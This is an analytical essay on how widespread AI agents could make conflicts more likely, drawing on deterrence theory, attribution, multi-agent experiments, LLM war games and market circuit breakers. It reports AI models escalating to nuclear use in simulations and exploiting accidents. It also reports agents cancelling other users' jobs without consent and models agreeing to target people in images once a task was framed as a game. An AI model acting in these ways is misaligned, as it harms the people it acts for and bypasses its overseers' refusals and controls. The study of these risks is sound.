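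An older school of thought held that wars become less frequent as the number of powers grows. Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, described this as one of the most widely accepted ideas about the balance of power. They expected alliances among many powers to cut across one another, so that opponents in one dispute would need each other in the next. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz took the opposite view, pointing to the relative peace between the two superpowers after 1945.

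AI weakens the argument that limited attention also helps keep many powers calm. A government with 20 rivals cannot watch them all as closely as it would watch one, but a holder of AI agents can assign a separate agent to each rival, and each agent can watch around the clock and react to everything it sees.

### One rival among many

In Schelling's two-sided model, a side holds back as long as the chance of a mistaken attack by its rival is below 1 − *h*, where *h* is the value of a successful surprise attack. To illustrate the case of many rivals, which the model does not cover, suppose that each of *k* rivals independently has a 1 per cent chance of attacking by mistake. The chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.99ᵏ, which passes the limit at 69 rivals when *h* is 0.5 and at 11 when *h* is 0.9. A holder that would feel safe facing any one of these rivals would then seem to have a reason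 to attack.

But one holder cannot attack all 69 others. Disabling one of them lowers the chance of a mistaken attack only from 50.0 to 49.5 per cent, and it gives the other 68 a reason to fear the attacker. If that fear raises each one's chance of attacking from 1 to 2 per cent, the chance that at least one attacks rises to 75 per cent. The extension badly overstates the pressure to preempt, because striking first no longer removes most of the danger.

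The two-sided logic applies again if one rival accounts for most of the risk. Suppose a holder has 20 rivals: 19 with a 1 per cent chance of attacking and one with a 40 per cent chance. The chance that at least one attacks is about 50 per cent, and disabling the dangerous rival cuts it to 17 per cent.

Shared software could also bring back the two-sided logic. If 69 holders all depended on the same program, a single flaw in it could let an attacker disable most of them at once, whereas no country could destroy 69 missile forces in a morning. The attacker would still have to worry about the few holders who had already installed a patch.

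Even if nobody preempts, more holders mean more accidents. If each of 100 holders has a 1 per cent chance of launching a serious attack by mistake in a given year, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them does.

### The argument over nuclear proliferation

Scholars have debated for decades whether the spread of nuclear weapons makes nuclear war more likely. *Proliferation and the Probability of War* (Brito and Intriligator, 1996) argues that most models cannot answer this question for deliberate war. A model would have to predict how much each country's probability of starting a nuclear war changes as the number of nuclear powers grows, not just whether it rises or falls.

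Suppose two nuclear powers each have a 2 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war in a given decade, for a total of about 4 per cent (these figures are invented). If the number of powers rises to ten and greater caution lowers each one's chance to 0.5 per cent, the total rises to 4.9 per cent. If caution lowers each one's chance to 0.3 per cent, the total falls to 3 per cent. Two experts could therefore agree that proliferation makes every country more careful and still disagree about whether it makes the world safer.

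Brito and Intriligator think the main effect of proliferation is probably on the risk of accidental or otherwise inadvertent war. If the same is true of AI agents, models of deliberate attack leave out the largest part of the problem.

The best-known version of the debate is between Waltz and Scott Sagan. Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, explains that both sides accept three conditions for safety: nobody attacks a new nuclear power while it is building its arsenal, its weapons can survive a first strike, and nobody uses them by accident or without permission. Waltz thought these conditions were easy to meet. He argued that nuclear weapons are small enough to hide, that a few surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack, and that leaders will take great care because they dread nuclear war. Sagan replied that armed forces often do not behave as their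 leaders intend, and may favour preventive war and neglect safety.

Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate between Sagan and Waltz an unfair fight, because a single case is enough to prove Sagan right and Waltz wrong. Knopf similarly argues that a theory that is usually right can still be a poor guide to policy if the exceptions are nuclear wars.

Waltz's case is weaker for AI agents than for nuclear weapons. Agents are easy to copy and hide, which helps meet the second condition, but they may exceed their instructions, which makes the third harder to meet. The dread is also missing, since few leaders fear losing a port for a week as much as they fear losing a city. But the lower stakes also weaken the point about Sagan, because the world could survive one bad accident with a cyber agent and learn from it.

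### Whom to blame

An attacker is harder to identify when there are more holders. Suppose investigators find evidence that is 20 times as likely if a particular suspect is guilty as if that suspect is innocent. If all suspects were equally likely to be guilty at the outset, the evidence makes that suspect's guilt 95 per cent likely when there are two suspects, 69 per cent when there are 10, and 17 per cent when there are 100.

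Misidentifying an attacker can also bring a state closer to war. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, the Pentagon discovered that someone was breaking into its networks through Abu Dhabi. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses the case as an example of misidentification, which it distinguishes from a false alarm, where there was no attack, and from a failure to detect a real one.

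Their model has one defender and several possible attackers. The defender sees an imperfect signal of who attacked and wants to punish only the guilty party. The main result is that one attacker's aggression encourages all the others, even if they have no contact with one another.

Suppose that a government cannot tell two suspects apart and will retaliate only against one that is at least 40 per cent likely to be guilty. If both attack equally often, each is 50 per cent likely to be guilty of any given attack, so each has to fear retaliation. If the first becomes three times as active as the second, the likelihood that the second is guilty falls to 25 per cent. The second can now attack without being punished, so it has a reason to attack more often.

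Attackers can also plant evidence against a more notorious suspect. American officials believe that Russian military hackers attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. In the model, the most aggressive actors are the most likely to be imitated. Baliga and colleagues therefore warn against deterring rivals one at a time. If the United States concentrates on deterring China and Russia, it encourages others to attack, which makes Chinese and Russian attacks harder to attribute.

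Better attribution does not always strengthen deterrence. Suppose investigators can say only that a suspect is 70 per cent likely to be guilty, and the government retaliates at that level. It then punishes every guilty suspect, along with some innocent ones. A more careful investigation might prove guilt in half the cases and leave the likelihood of guilt at 40 per cent in the other half, which the government considers too low to justify retaliation. It no longer punishes any innocent suspects, but about two in seven guilty suspects escape.

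That may be a good trade when retaliation could start a war. Punishing an innocent holder brings in a new party with good reason to regard the punishment as an unprovoked attack. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender who can commit to a policy in advance should retaliate more after some kinds of attack, but may do better to retaliate less when the evidence is especially ambiguous. A standing order to counterattack the most likely culprit does not allow for that restraint.

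The same problem affects deterrence of more serious attacks. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, lists the loss of confident attribution among the ways AI could cause deterrence to fail.

### Provoking a clash between others

A holder too weak to fight a war may still be able to start one between two others. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) uses a model to show how an extremist could do this with only a public message.

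Two leaders, A and B, each choose whether to be aggressive or peaceful. Being aggressive has a cost *c*, which differs between leaders and which each keeps private. It brings a benefit *μ* if the other leader is peaceful. A leader who stays peaceful while the other is aggressive loses *d*. If *p* is the chance that the other will be aggressive, aggression is the better choice when

*c* < *μ* + (*d* − *μ*)*p*.

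When *d* is larger than *μ*, fear of the other side makes aggression more attractive. If *μ* = 2, *d* = 6 and every cost from 0 to 10 is equally likely, leaders left to themselves are aggressive when their cost is below 3.3. Each is therefore aggressive a third of the time, and both are peaceful in 44 per cent of cases.

Suppose there is also an extremist who knows A's cost and wants A to be aggressive. The extremist gains nothing by provoking A if A would be aggressive anyway or would stay peaceful whatever happened, so the extremist sends an alarming message only when A's cost is between about 3.4 and 4.4, where fear can change A's mind. B understands what the message means and becomes much more likely to be aggressive. A expects this and is aggressive too.

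The extremist sends the message in only 10 per cent of cases, but the chance of peace falls from 44 to 36 per cent. Part of that fall comes from the cases in which the extremist sends no message. B can then infer that A is not one of the wavering leaders who would have stayed peaceful if left alone, so B becomes slightly more wary.

Both leaders would be better off without the extremist, but they cannot agree to ignore the message, because it contains real information about A. A leader who ignores a provocation may also look weak at home. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of December 2001, when militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency attacked the Indian parliament. India mobilised for war, and Pakistan moved troops from the Afghan border to face India.

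Adding extremists can make conflict more or less likely. In the numerical example, a second extremist on B's side lowers the chance of peace further, to 33 per cent. With other values, it could raise that chance, because what the second extremist reveals about B can make A harder to frighten.

The extremist in this model is a political insider. An outsider who does not know how close A is to changing course may provoke B while A stays peaceful, which is the worst result for the extremist. Baliga and Sjöström find that an outsider is more likely to benefit from provocation when tension is already high. This should deter many would-be provocateurs when tension is low. But the extremist in their model can only talk, while the holder of a capable agent could attack B through servers in A's country. B would then be responding to an apparent attack by A, and the provocateur would need to know much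 less about either leader.

Small wars can also draw in large powers that nobody set out to provoke. Kempkey and colleagues break this risk into four factors: how often smaller conflicts occur, how often great powers join them on opposite sides, how often that leads to escalation, and how often attempts to de-escalate fail. They do not estimate these figures. If there were 60 such conflicts a year and the other three factors were 10, 5 and 10 per cent, there would be about 0.03 great-power wars a year, or one every 33 years. If de-escalation failed 20 per cent of the time instead of 10, the risk would double.

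No proxy war led to a full-scale war between the superpowers during the Cold War. Kempkey and colleagues credit this partly to direct communication, to decisions that could take hours, and to the distance that governments could keep from the forces they sponsored. Faster weapons leave less time for decisions, and autonomous ones may make that distance harder to keep. This argument holds only if smaller actors get capable AI. Kempkey and colleagues also assess only the direction of each effect, so they do not show that the added risk is large.

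### When everyone has their own agent

Agents can work badly together even when nobody is hostile. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) used 77 simulated scenarios and up to five leading models to compare a single agent serving every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The agents had to share something scarce in each of four settings: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group food order and a queue for adding code to a software release. The teams produced worse results for the group in all four.

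The gap between the single agent and the team was widest for the computing budget. Between 4 and 16 researchers each wanted an agent to run jobs overnight, and the budget was too small for all the jobs. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result and the team achieved 30 per cent. Many agents did nothing. With a smaller Anthropic model, Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen.

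Agents running on OpenAI's models and on the Chinese model Qwen cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. This is worrying for less friendly settings, because an agent trained only to get good results could learn that overriding others improves its results.

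The group orders revealed a different problem. One user in each group made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish or eating early because of medication. In 94 to 99 per cent of completed runs, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But in only 47 to 67 per cent of completed runs did that agent have the request in view when it ordered, because it often acted before the message arrived. In a crisis, a message saying that an attack was an accident would likewise not help if it arrived after the counterattack.

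Fairly simple changes often helped. When Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed Opus 5 runs with a rule that blocked any order until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent succeeded, compared with 45 per cent without the rule. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71 to 95 per cent, above the single agent's 84 per cent. But for four of the five models, clinic teams that could not exchange messages did at least as well as those that could, probably because they still shared patients' notes.

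The experiment is stronger evidence of confusion than of escalation. The users' requests competed only mildly and left room for compromise, the agents had no weapons, and one of their most common failures was doing too little. Rival governments would also reject the simplest remedy, letting one agent act for everyone.

### Shared models and shared mistakes

A hundred holders may run only a few models, so their agents may make the same mistake at the same time. The table shows the effect, assuming that each model has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault that a particular event would expose, and that a fault affects every holder that runs the model.

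| Models in use among 100 holders | Chance that any holder's agents fail | Holders that fail together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 different models | 63% | Usually one or two |
| 4 models, with 25 holders each | 4% | Usually 25 |
| 1 model | 1% | All 100 |

In every row, an average of one holder's agents fail. When holders use many different models, failures are frequent but isolated, and other holders' agents can help contain the damage. Failures are rare when all holders share one model, but they affect everyone. If 100 defensive agents all mistook the same faulty software update for an attack, they could all retaliate within seconds, as trading programs sell together on the same news.

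*Worse Together* offers some evidence that copies of a model share habits. When Sonnet 5's agents in its clinic failed to give an urgent patient an appointment in time, they usually offered something else, such as a place on a waiting list. Opus 5's agents more often booked the patient for a later day. A clinic that used only one of these models would tend to fail its patients in the same way.

Models from different companies shared other behaviours. Paliskara and colleagues tested two models from Anthropic and two from OpenAI on group orders. With all four, an agent overrode another user's request in 65 to 77 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models from several companies could misjudge whether their targets were real. Using different suppliers may therefore provide less variety than it appears to.

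None of this shows how often different models fail on the same event, which matters most for the table. If they often fail together, that also weakens the case for many holders as a check on tyranny. A hundred holders that depend on one model could all lose their agents to the same flaw, and whoever knew about the flaw first would have much of the concentrated power that wide ownership was supposed to prevent.

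### Who has capable agents, and who has a reason to fight

Capable agents are already widely available. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whereas developers keep closed models on their own computers. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave an October estimate of six to seven months. For general ability, Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026.

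These models can already do damage. Firefox's developers publish fixes to the browser's code before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, had used such fixes to work out how to attack six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The attack required only one click from the user.

The largest models are still far too big for a home computer's memory. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi-K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes. Governments, companies and well-funded criminals can rent enough machines to run such a model. Individuals may soon be able to run comparable ones, since Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small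 enough for consumer hardware matched the best ones within a year.

Most of these holders have nothing to gain from a war. A shipping company wants its ships to sail, and it can sue a competitor or call the police. A criminal gang that demands ransoms needs victims who can still pay. Such holders can cause accidents and do a lot of harm, but they have little reason to attack first out of fear, because few of their rivals are trying to destroy them.

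Groups that are already fighting, by contrast, can adopt a cheap weapon quickly. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. The cartels gained this ability through human skill, not AI.

In late 2025, Generous and colleagues saw no sign that AI had enabled individuals or small groups to threaten a nation's survival. They cautioned that this might reflect only the technology of the time, and agents have improved a lot since then. For now, a small group that wants a major war would probably have to get larger powers to fight each other. The easiest targets are pairs of states that already expect each other to attack and have authorized their agents to respond.

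## What war games show about people and AI agents

Researchers use war games to study how AI agents would behave in a crisis between two nuclear powers, because they can't provoke a real one. The players, who can be people, AI models or both, take the parts of governments or commanders, read about a crisis and choose what to do. Organisers or fixed rules then determine what happens next.

In an essay for War on the Rocks, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie distinguish games that train people from games designed to answer a question. A game can reveal a route to war that planners had overlooked. If researchers run it many times and change one thing, they can also learn whether that thing matters. They cannot learn how likely a real war is, because the organisers chose the crisis and the players know that nobody will die. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) adds that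 games strongly bias players towards action.

The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 US war game that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The game shocked its participants and helped move US policy away from the idea that governments could control nuclear escalation. It was a useful warning, but it is weak evidence of how often such games end in nuclear war, because a game that ends that way one time in ten can do so on its first run.

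### People in command of autonomous forces

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a war game in which people commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also signaled resolve by putting their systems on different autonomy settings.

A commander who tries to look determined by giving machines more freedom to fire also removes the pause in which someone could notice an error. In Schelling's terms, the threat becomes more believable partly because a mistaken attack has become more likely. Wong and colleagues also suggest that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis.

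The paper describes its work as exploratory. It rests on a single game about weapons that armed forces mostly did not yet have, so the game's designers had to decide in advance how quickly and how well the machines would act. The game is therefore better evidence of how people behave than of how such machines would.

Players at Stanford University's Hoover Institution were more cautious. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs its war-gaming programme, has run games on AI and escalation for several years. *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) cited recent Stanford games that September alongside the false intelligence report about a Chinese ship. The journalist Joshua Keating played in a Stanford game in autumn 2025 and describes it in Vox's *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026).

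Keating's group played China's top military leaders. American and Chinese ships were gathering near Taiwan, and a Chinese naval commander asked to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the fleet's defences, tell friend from foe and return fire. The system had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. If each identification carried an independent 5 per cent risk of error, the chance of at least one mistake in 20 identifications would be 64 per cent. The group switched the system on but required a person to give the final order to fire. A few days later in the game, the system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship anyway, killing some people on board. Soon the United States was close to declaring an alliance with Taiwan and basing troops there.

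Every group in the game kept a person in the loop, despite assurances that the system was reliable and no matter how dangerous the crisis became. This is weak evidence against the claim that speed will force people out of decisions, because the players were in a conference room and could not lose a real ship by deciding slowly. The malfunction was part of the script, so the game cannot show how often such a system would fail or how often a human check would stop the failure.

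People also misread each other's signals. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Since people's own record is poor, a claim that AI agents misread rivals more than people do needs a direct comparison between the two.

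### Early tests of language models

In the first well-known test of language models in this role, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) let models run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. They tested five models, ten times each, from three starting points: peace, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models tended to escalate, often by building up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, which had not gone through the training that makes a chatbot safer, was the most prone to extreme acts.

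Popular accounts are starker. OODA Loop's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, which summarises a Politico article, says that almost all of these models preferred to escalate aggressively and used firepower indiscriminately. The study is also less informative about conflict among many actors with AI agents than its eight countries suggest, because the same model ran all eight in any one game and a single tendency could appear eight times.

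*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the responses of language models and 107 national security experts to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts responded alike on about half of 21 possible actions. On the others, the models could be more aggressive, depending on how the researchers set up the game.

For NSI's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a group at George Mason University gave the same crisis, over an American destroyer stranded near Taiwan, to one committee of people and one committee played entirely by GPT-4. Any difference between the two could be ordinary variation between committees, so a useful comparison of people and machines would need many committees of each kind.

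All these models are now several generations old. Newer ones are much more capable, but they do not seem less prone to escalate. Keating reports that Schneider has seen heavy nuclear signalling and use when popular chatbots play her games, similar to the results of a study at King's College London. In a September podcast, *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen*, Schneider and McSpadden (2026) discussed why models tend to escalate once the stakes become open-ended.

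### The King's College London tournament

In the most detailed study of recent models, *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

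On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides' actions took effect simultaneously. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not where they ranked on this scale.

The most quoted result is that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games. These weapons are meant for the battlefield, not for destroying cities. The table gives fuller results, with Payne's percentages converted into counts. Each model played 14 sides.

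| Level reached at least once | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | All 42 sides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear alerts and threats, or higher | 14 | 14 | 13 | 41 (98%) |
| Limited nuclear use, or higher | 12 | 11 | 9 | 32 (76%) |
| Threat of all-out attack, or higher | 9 | 4 | 5 | 18 (43%) |
| All-out nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 (7%) |

The 95 per cent figure counts a game if either side crossed the line for limited nuclear use. Counting each side separately gives 76 per cent. Even that may be too high, because the scale places a threat of all-out attack above limited nuclear use, so a side that went straight to the threat would count as having crossed the line, perhaps without using a nuclear weapon. Claude described one such threat as "staying below actual nuclear use".

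All-out war was rare, and only Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing less severe actions. Under the rules, a nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of turning out one to three steps more severe than the player intended, and only that player knew it was an accident.

Payne reports that opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions. No side chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any side took was to return to the starting line, which made up 7 per cent of choices.

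Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than any other model's. Twelve of the games had a final turn that players knew about in advance. GPT-5.2 reached the level of limited nuclear use on all eight sides it played with a deadline, but on only one of the six it played without one. If deadlines made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur by chance about once in 330 times. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one.

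The deadline may not be the whole cause. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, including a regime fighting for survival and a fear of a first strike, and Payne accepts that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The deadline limited the number of turns, not the time for each, so it did not make anyone think faster. It was more like the expiry date on a cyberweapon, because a side that was losing with one turn left had nothing to gain by holding back its strongest option.

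The tournament is small, and better models have since replaced all three that played. But it shows that a model's restraint in one kind of crisis is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. For example, a government that tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline might have thought it safe.

### Did the rules or the models cause the escalation?

Payne's scoring rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead won the game outright. A side that held back while its opponent escalated therefore lost territory. GPT-5.2 held back in the open-ended games and lost them.

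The rules also penalized fighting, which wore down both sides' forces, and all-out war, which ended the game if both sides chose it on the same turn. But two games ended on the last turn with a nuclear strike that counted as a victory, when in a real war the victor's cities might be burning by then. A model that had worked out how to win this game would use nuclear weapons more readily than one that had worked out how to help a country survive.

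The rate of nuclear use was remarkably high by historical standards, as Payne says, but no government since 1945 has faced the game's rules. The study had no human comparison group, and people playing the same game might have used nuclear weapons nearly as often.

A game run by League and Dawson suggests more directly that the rules affect the outcome. AI players led Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with a bitter border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. The researchers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, without demonstrations. Finally, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

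This suggests that the objective did more than the weapons to cause escalation, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their first two versions also escalated less than Payne's games, and they do not know which difference in design explains this. One difference is that they let players describe their moves freely, while Payne had players choose from a menu.

Panda and Reddie instead blame the writing that models are trained on, which they argue is full of coercion and deterrence theory and contains much less about calming a crisis. They suggest in War on the Rocks that nuclear strategists may now have a responsibility to think about how their work shapes AI. The Decoder reports that Schneider's team also suspects the training data, and quotes her as saying that it is "almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation".

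Escalation in these games probably depends on both the models and the rules. In one of Payne's scenarios, about a fragmenting alliance, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to the threat of all-out attack, while GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The scoring was identical, so the models must have responded to it differently. But only Red's objective changed in the last version of League and Dawson's game, which makes it hard to attribute the results to the models alone. A model that is calm by default may still escalate when someone orders it to win.

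*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) substantially reduced models' escalation in an earlier study's war game by making two simple changes to the game, neither of which required retraining the models. Keating also mentions research in which better prompts led models to less escalatory options. These results are encouraging for a government that wants cautious advice, but less so for a crisis among many holders, because whoever writes an instruction that discourages escalation can also remove it, and a holder who expects rivals to give way may prefer an agent without one.

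### Whether the models take it seriously

A model may escalate because it thinks it is playing a game. In Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), researchers asked models to find people and targets in drone and satellite images. The models usually complied, and those that refused at first complied once the researchers made them think the task was a game. If models behave worse when they think a situation is fictional, war games may overstate how badly they would behave with real weapons.

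But an agent in a real conflict might mistake its targets for part of a game, as Mythos 5 often did in the follow-up to the AI Security Institute's test. An operator could also describe a real attack as an exercise to get past a refusal. So although the objection is a good reason not to treat the rate of nuclear use in a game as a forecast, it is a weaker reason to dismiss the behaviour.

How a game's outcomes are determined can also bias its results. In *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin (2026) warns about games in which language models choose the moves and also judge their outcomes. If a player orders a patrol and the judging model describes it as a provocation, the other side responds to a provocation that nobody ordered. Matlin calls this escalation through adjudication. Rivera and colleagues' study ran this risk because a separate model described the consequences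 of each day's actions. Payne avoided it by calculating the results with fixed rules, although those rules had the bias towards escalation built in.

Matlin concludes that nobody should use such games to guide policy without an auditable case that they are safe, but that they are useful for exposing faults in AI agents. That seems about right, since an agent that launches a nuclear attack in one game out of twenty has a fault for its developers to fix, whatever the rate would be outside the game.

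AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* raises a different objection. It argues that governments are unlikely ever to let machines make nuclear launch decisions, and that AI is more likely to increase the danger through arms races, miscalculation and machine speed. Payne agrees that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions. But commanders can still take a model's advice, and Keating notes that the top American general in South Korea has said he regularly consults ChatGPT to help with command decisions. Those who hold AI agents are also much more willing to let one act alone in a computer network, where it may behave as models do in the war games, with fewer people watching.

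### Machine speed, accidents and cascades

None of the games with AI players reproduces machine speed. In Payne's games, both sides' moves took effect together, so the faster side gained nothing. The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, or nearly 1,200 for each decision. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's advisers spoke about 260,000 words in 43 hours of recorded meetings. At that pace, the reasoning in an average game would take about six hours to say aloud, but a model can produce it in minutes.

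Games with people are slower still. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game in which people face an AI-powered adversary after a Russian drilling platform anchors in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The game's five turns cover about 24 hours, or roughly one decision every five hours. That pace may be realistic for a NATO council, but it leaves out the thousands of moves that agents could make between meetings.

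The evidence from AI players is mostly about deliberate escalation. Models often understood the danger and chose to escalate anyway. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that both sides were in "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral", then escalated massively to avoid looking weak. A circuit breaker designed to catch malfunctions would not have caught this, because the escalation was deliberate.

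The games provide less evidence about accidents. At least one occurred in 86 per cent of Payne's games, but that figure mainly reflects the probabilities written into the rules. With a 10 per cent risk per nuclear-level action, a game with 13 such actions has a 75 per cent chance of at least one accident. The models' responses are more informative. Several identified that an accident had made them look more reckless than they were, and some chose to exploit this. A holder seeking that advantage would not want to correct the other side's mistake, which is a problem for any plan that relies on governments to admit accidents quickly.

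RAND's game comes closest to showing a cascade, because the speed of the systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. In Payne's games, two copies of Claude playing each other reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and finished by the seventh, while two copies of GPT-5.2 were still signalling at turn 40. Whether replies escalate or die out can therefore depend on which model both sides use. But the two players in each of Payne's games chose their replies deliberately, whereas a market crash involves many programs reacting at once.

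A better test would let people and models play by the same rules, allow the faster side to move more often, and include several actors with different models. Payne lists crises with more than two parties among the next steps, and League and Dawson want researchers to run war games as controlled experiments. Researchers would need about 435 runs of each version of the game to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a rule change had raised the rate of all-out war from 5 to 10 per cent. Few institutions could assemble experts for that many games, but AI models could play them in a few days. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that this kind of exploration may be the most stabilising use of AI in nuclear strategy, because it could help leaders see where escalation tends to get out of control and where they can contain it.

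## What could interrupt a machine-speed conflict

Exchanges have long experience stopping automated systems that react to one another. In 2010, a five-second halt ended the fall of the E-mini. The halt was too short for people to think much, but it gave slower trading programs enough time to calculate the prices at which they would buy.

Kirilenko and colleagues recommend that exchanges use such pauses more readily, whenever buy and sell orders are badly out of balance, and reopen with an auction. In continuous trading, everyone hurries because the fastest trader takes the last good price. A reopening auction removes that incentive because the exchange collects all the orders before it fills any. Kirilenko and colleagues prefer this to taxes or limits on fast traders because they expect other investors to end up paying for those.

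A pause in attacks would give engineers time to restore damaged systems and officials time to call the other side and ask what happened. Ending the pause safely would be harder than reopening a financial market after a trading halt. Traders return because they want to trade, but rivals may each fear that the other will attack in the first second. A pause that ended on a timer could therefore itself be dangerous. It would be safer to keep automated attacks off until a person on each side chose to allow them again.

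A financial exchange can halt trading because every order passes through its computers. Similarly, a government could order all the companies in its territory to switch off their counterattacks. But in a conflict between governments, each can halt only its own agents. Kirilenko and colleagues acknowledge that coordination is hard even in finance, because competing exchanges answer to regulators with conflicting aims.

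### Price limits and their equivalent

Since 2013, American exchanges have also limited how fast the price of a single share can move, under the "limit up, limit down" (LULD) Plan. According to the plan's website, for most of the day shares in large companies may not trade more than 5 per cent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. When the market reaches a limit, traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel the orders there. Otherwise, the listing exchange halts trading in the share for five minutes. A committee made up of the exchanges and the brokerage industry's own regulator runs the system under the SEC.

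More than 90 per cent of these episodes end within five seconds, according to the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019), so the market seldom needs the full halt.

An equivalent for autonomous agents might cap the number of outside systems they may attack in five minutes. An agent that reached the cap would stop for 15 seconds while a separate program checked the evidence, and would call a person only if the check failed. Any holder could install this without the others' agreement. Many false alarms would then end without waking anyone, so people would be less likely to start ignoring the alarm. The cap should apply only to attacks on others, because an intruder would have good reason to trigger a halt that also froze the victim's defences.

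Regulators spent years correcting the system of limits. Repeated halts on 24 August 2015 exposed a weakness in how trading restarted, and since late 2017 no exchange may resume trading in a halted share until the exchange that lists it has held an auction. Tighter limits stop more mistaken trades but also more legitimate ones. In 2019 the SEC approved narrower limits for the first 15 minutes of the day, although past data suggested that shares might hit them four times as often. Regulators could make such adjustments because they had records of thousands of incidents. Rival states would have very few such records and would be reluctant to share them.

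### When a halt hastens the rush

Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it comes, so that they are not stuck with falling shares. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide halt triggered by a 5 per cent fall. It went off on two of its first four days, and the authorities quickly abolished it, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to calm the market and only delayed the discovery of what shares were worth.

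*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models how trading changes as a market approaches a halt and compares the results with trading in the E-mini. Prices swing more and trading picks up as the halt gets closer, which makes the halt more likely. The American market-wide halt stops trading for 15 minutes after a 7 per cent fall. It was triggered four times in ten days in March 2020, and Hui Chen told Vereckey that the market had shown no obvious signs of malfunction and would probably have been fine without it.

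The evidence is mixed. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 short interruptions on two European trading venues and found that trading slowed as prices neared the limit, whether or not the venue disclosed the limit. A likely reason this differs from other findings is that short interruptions don't stop traders from trading for long.

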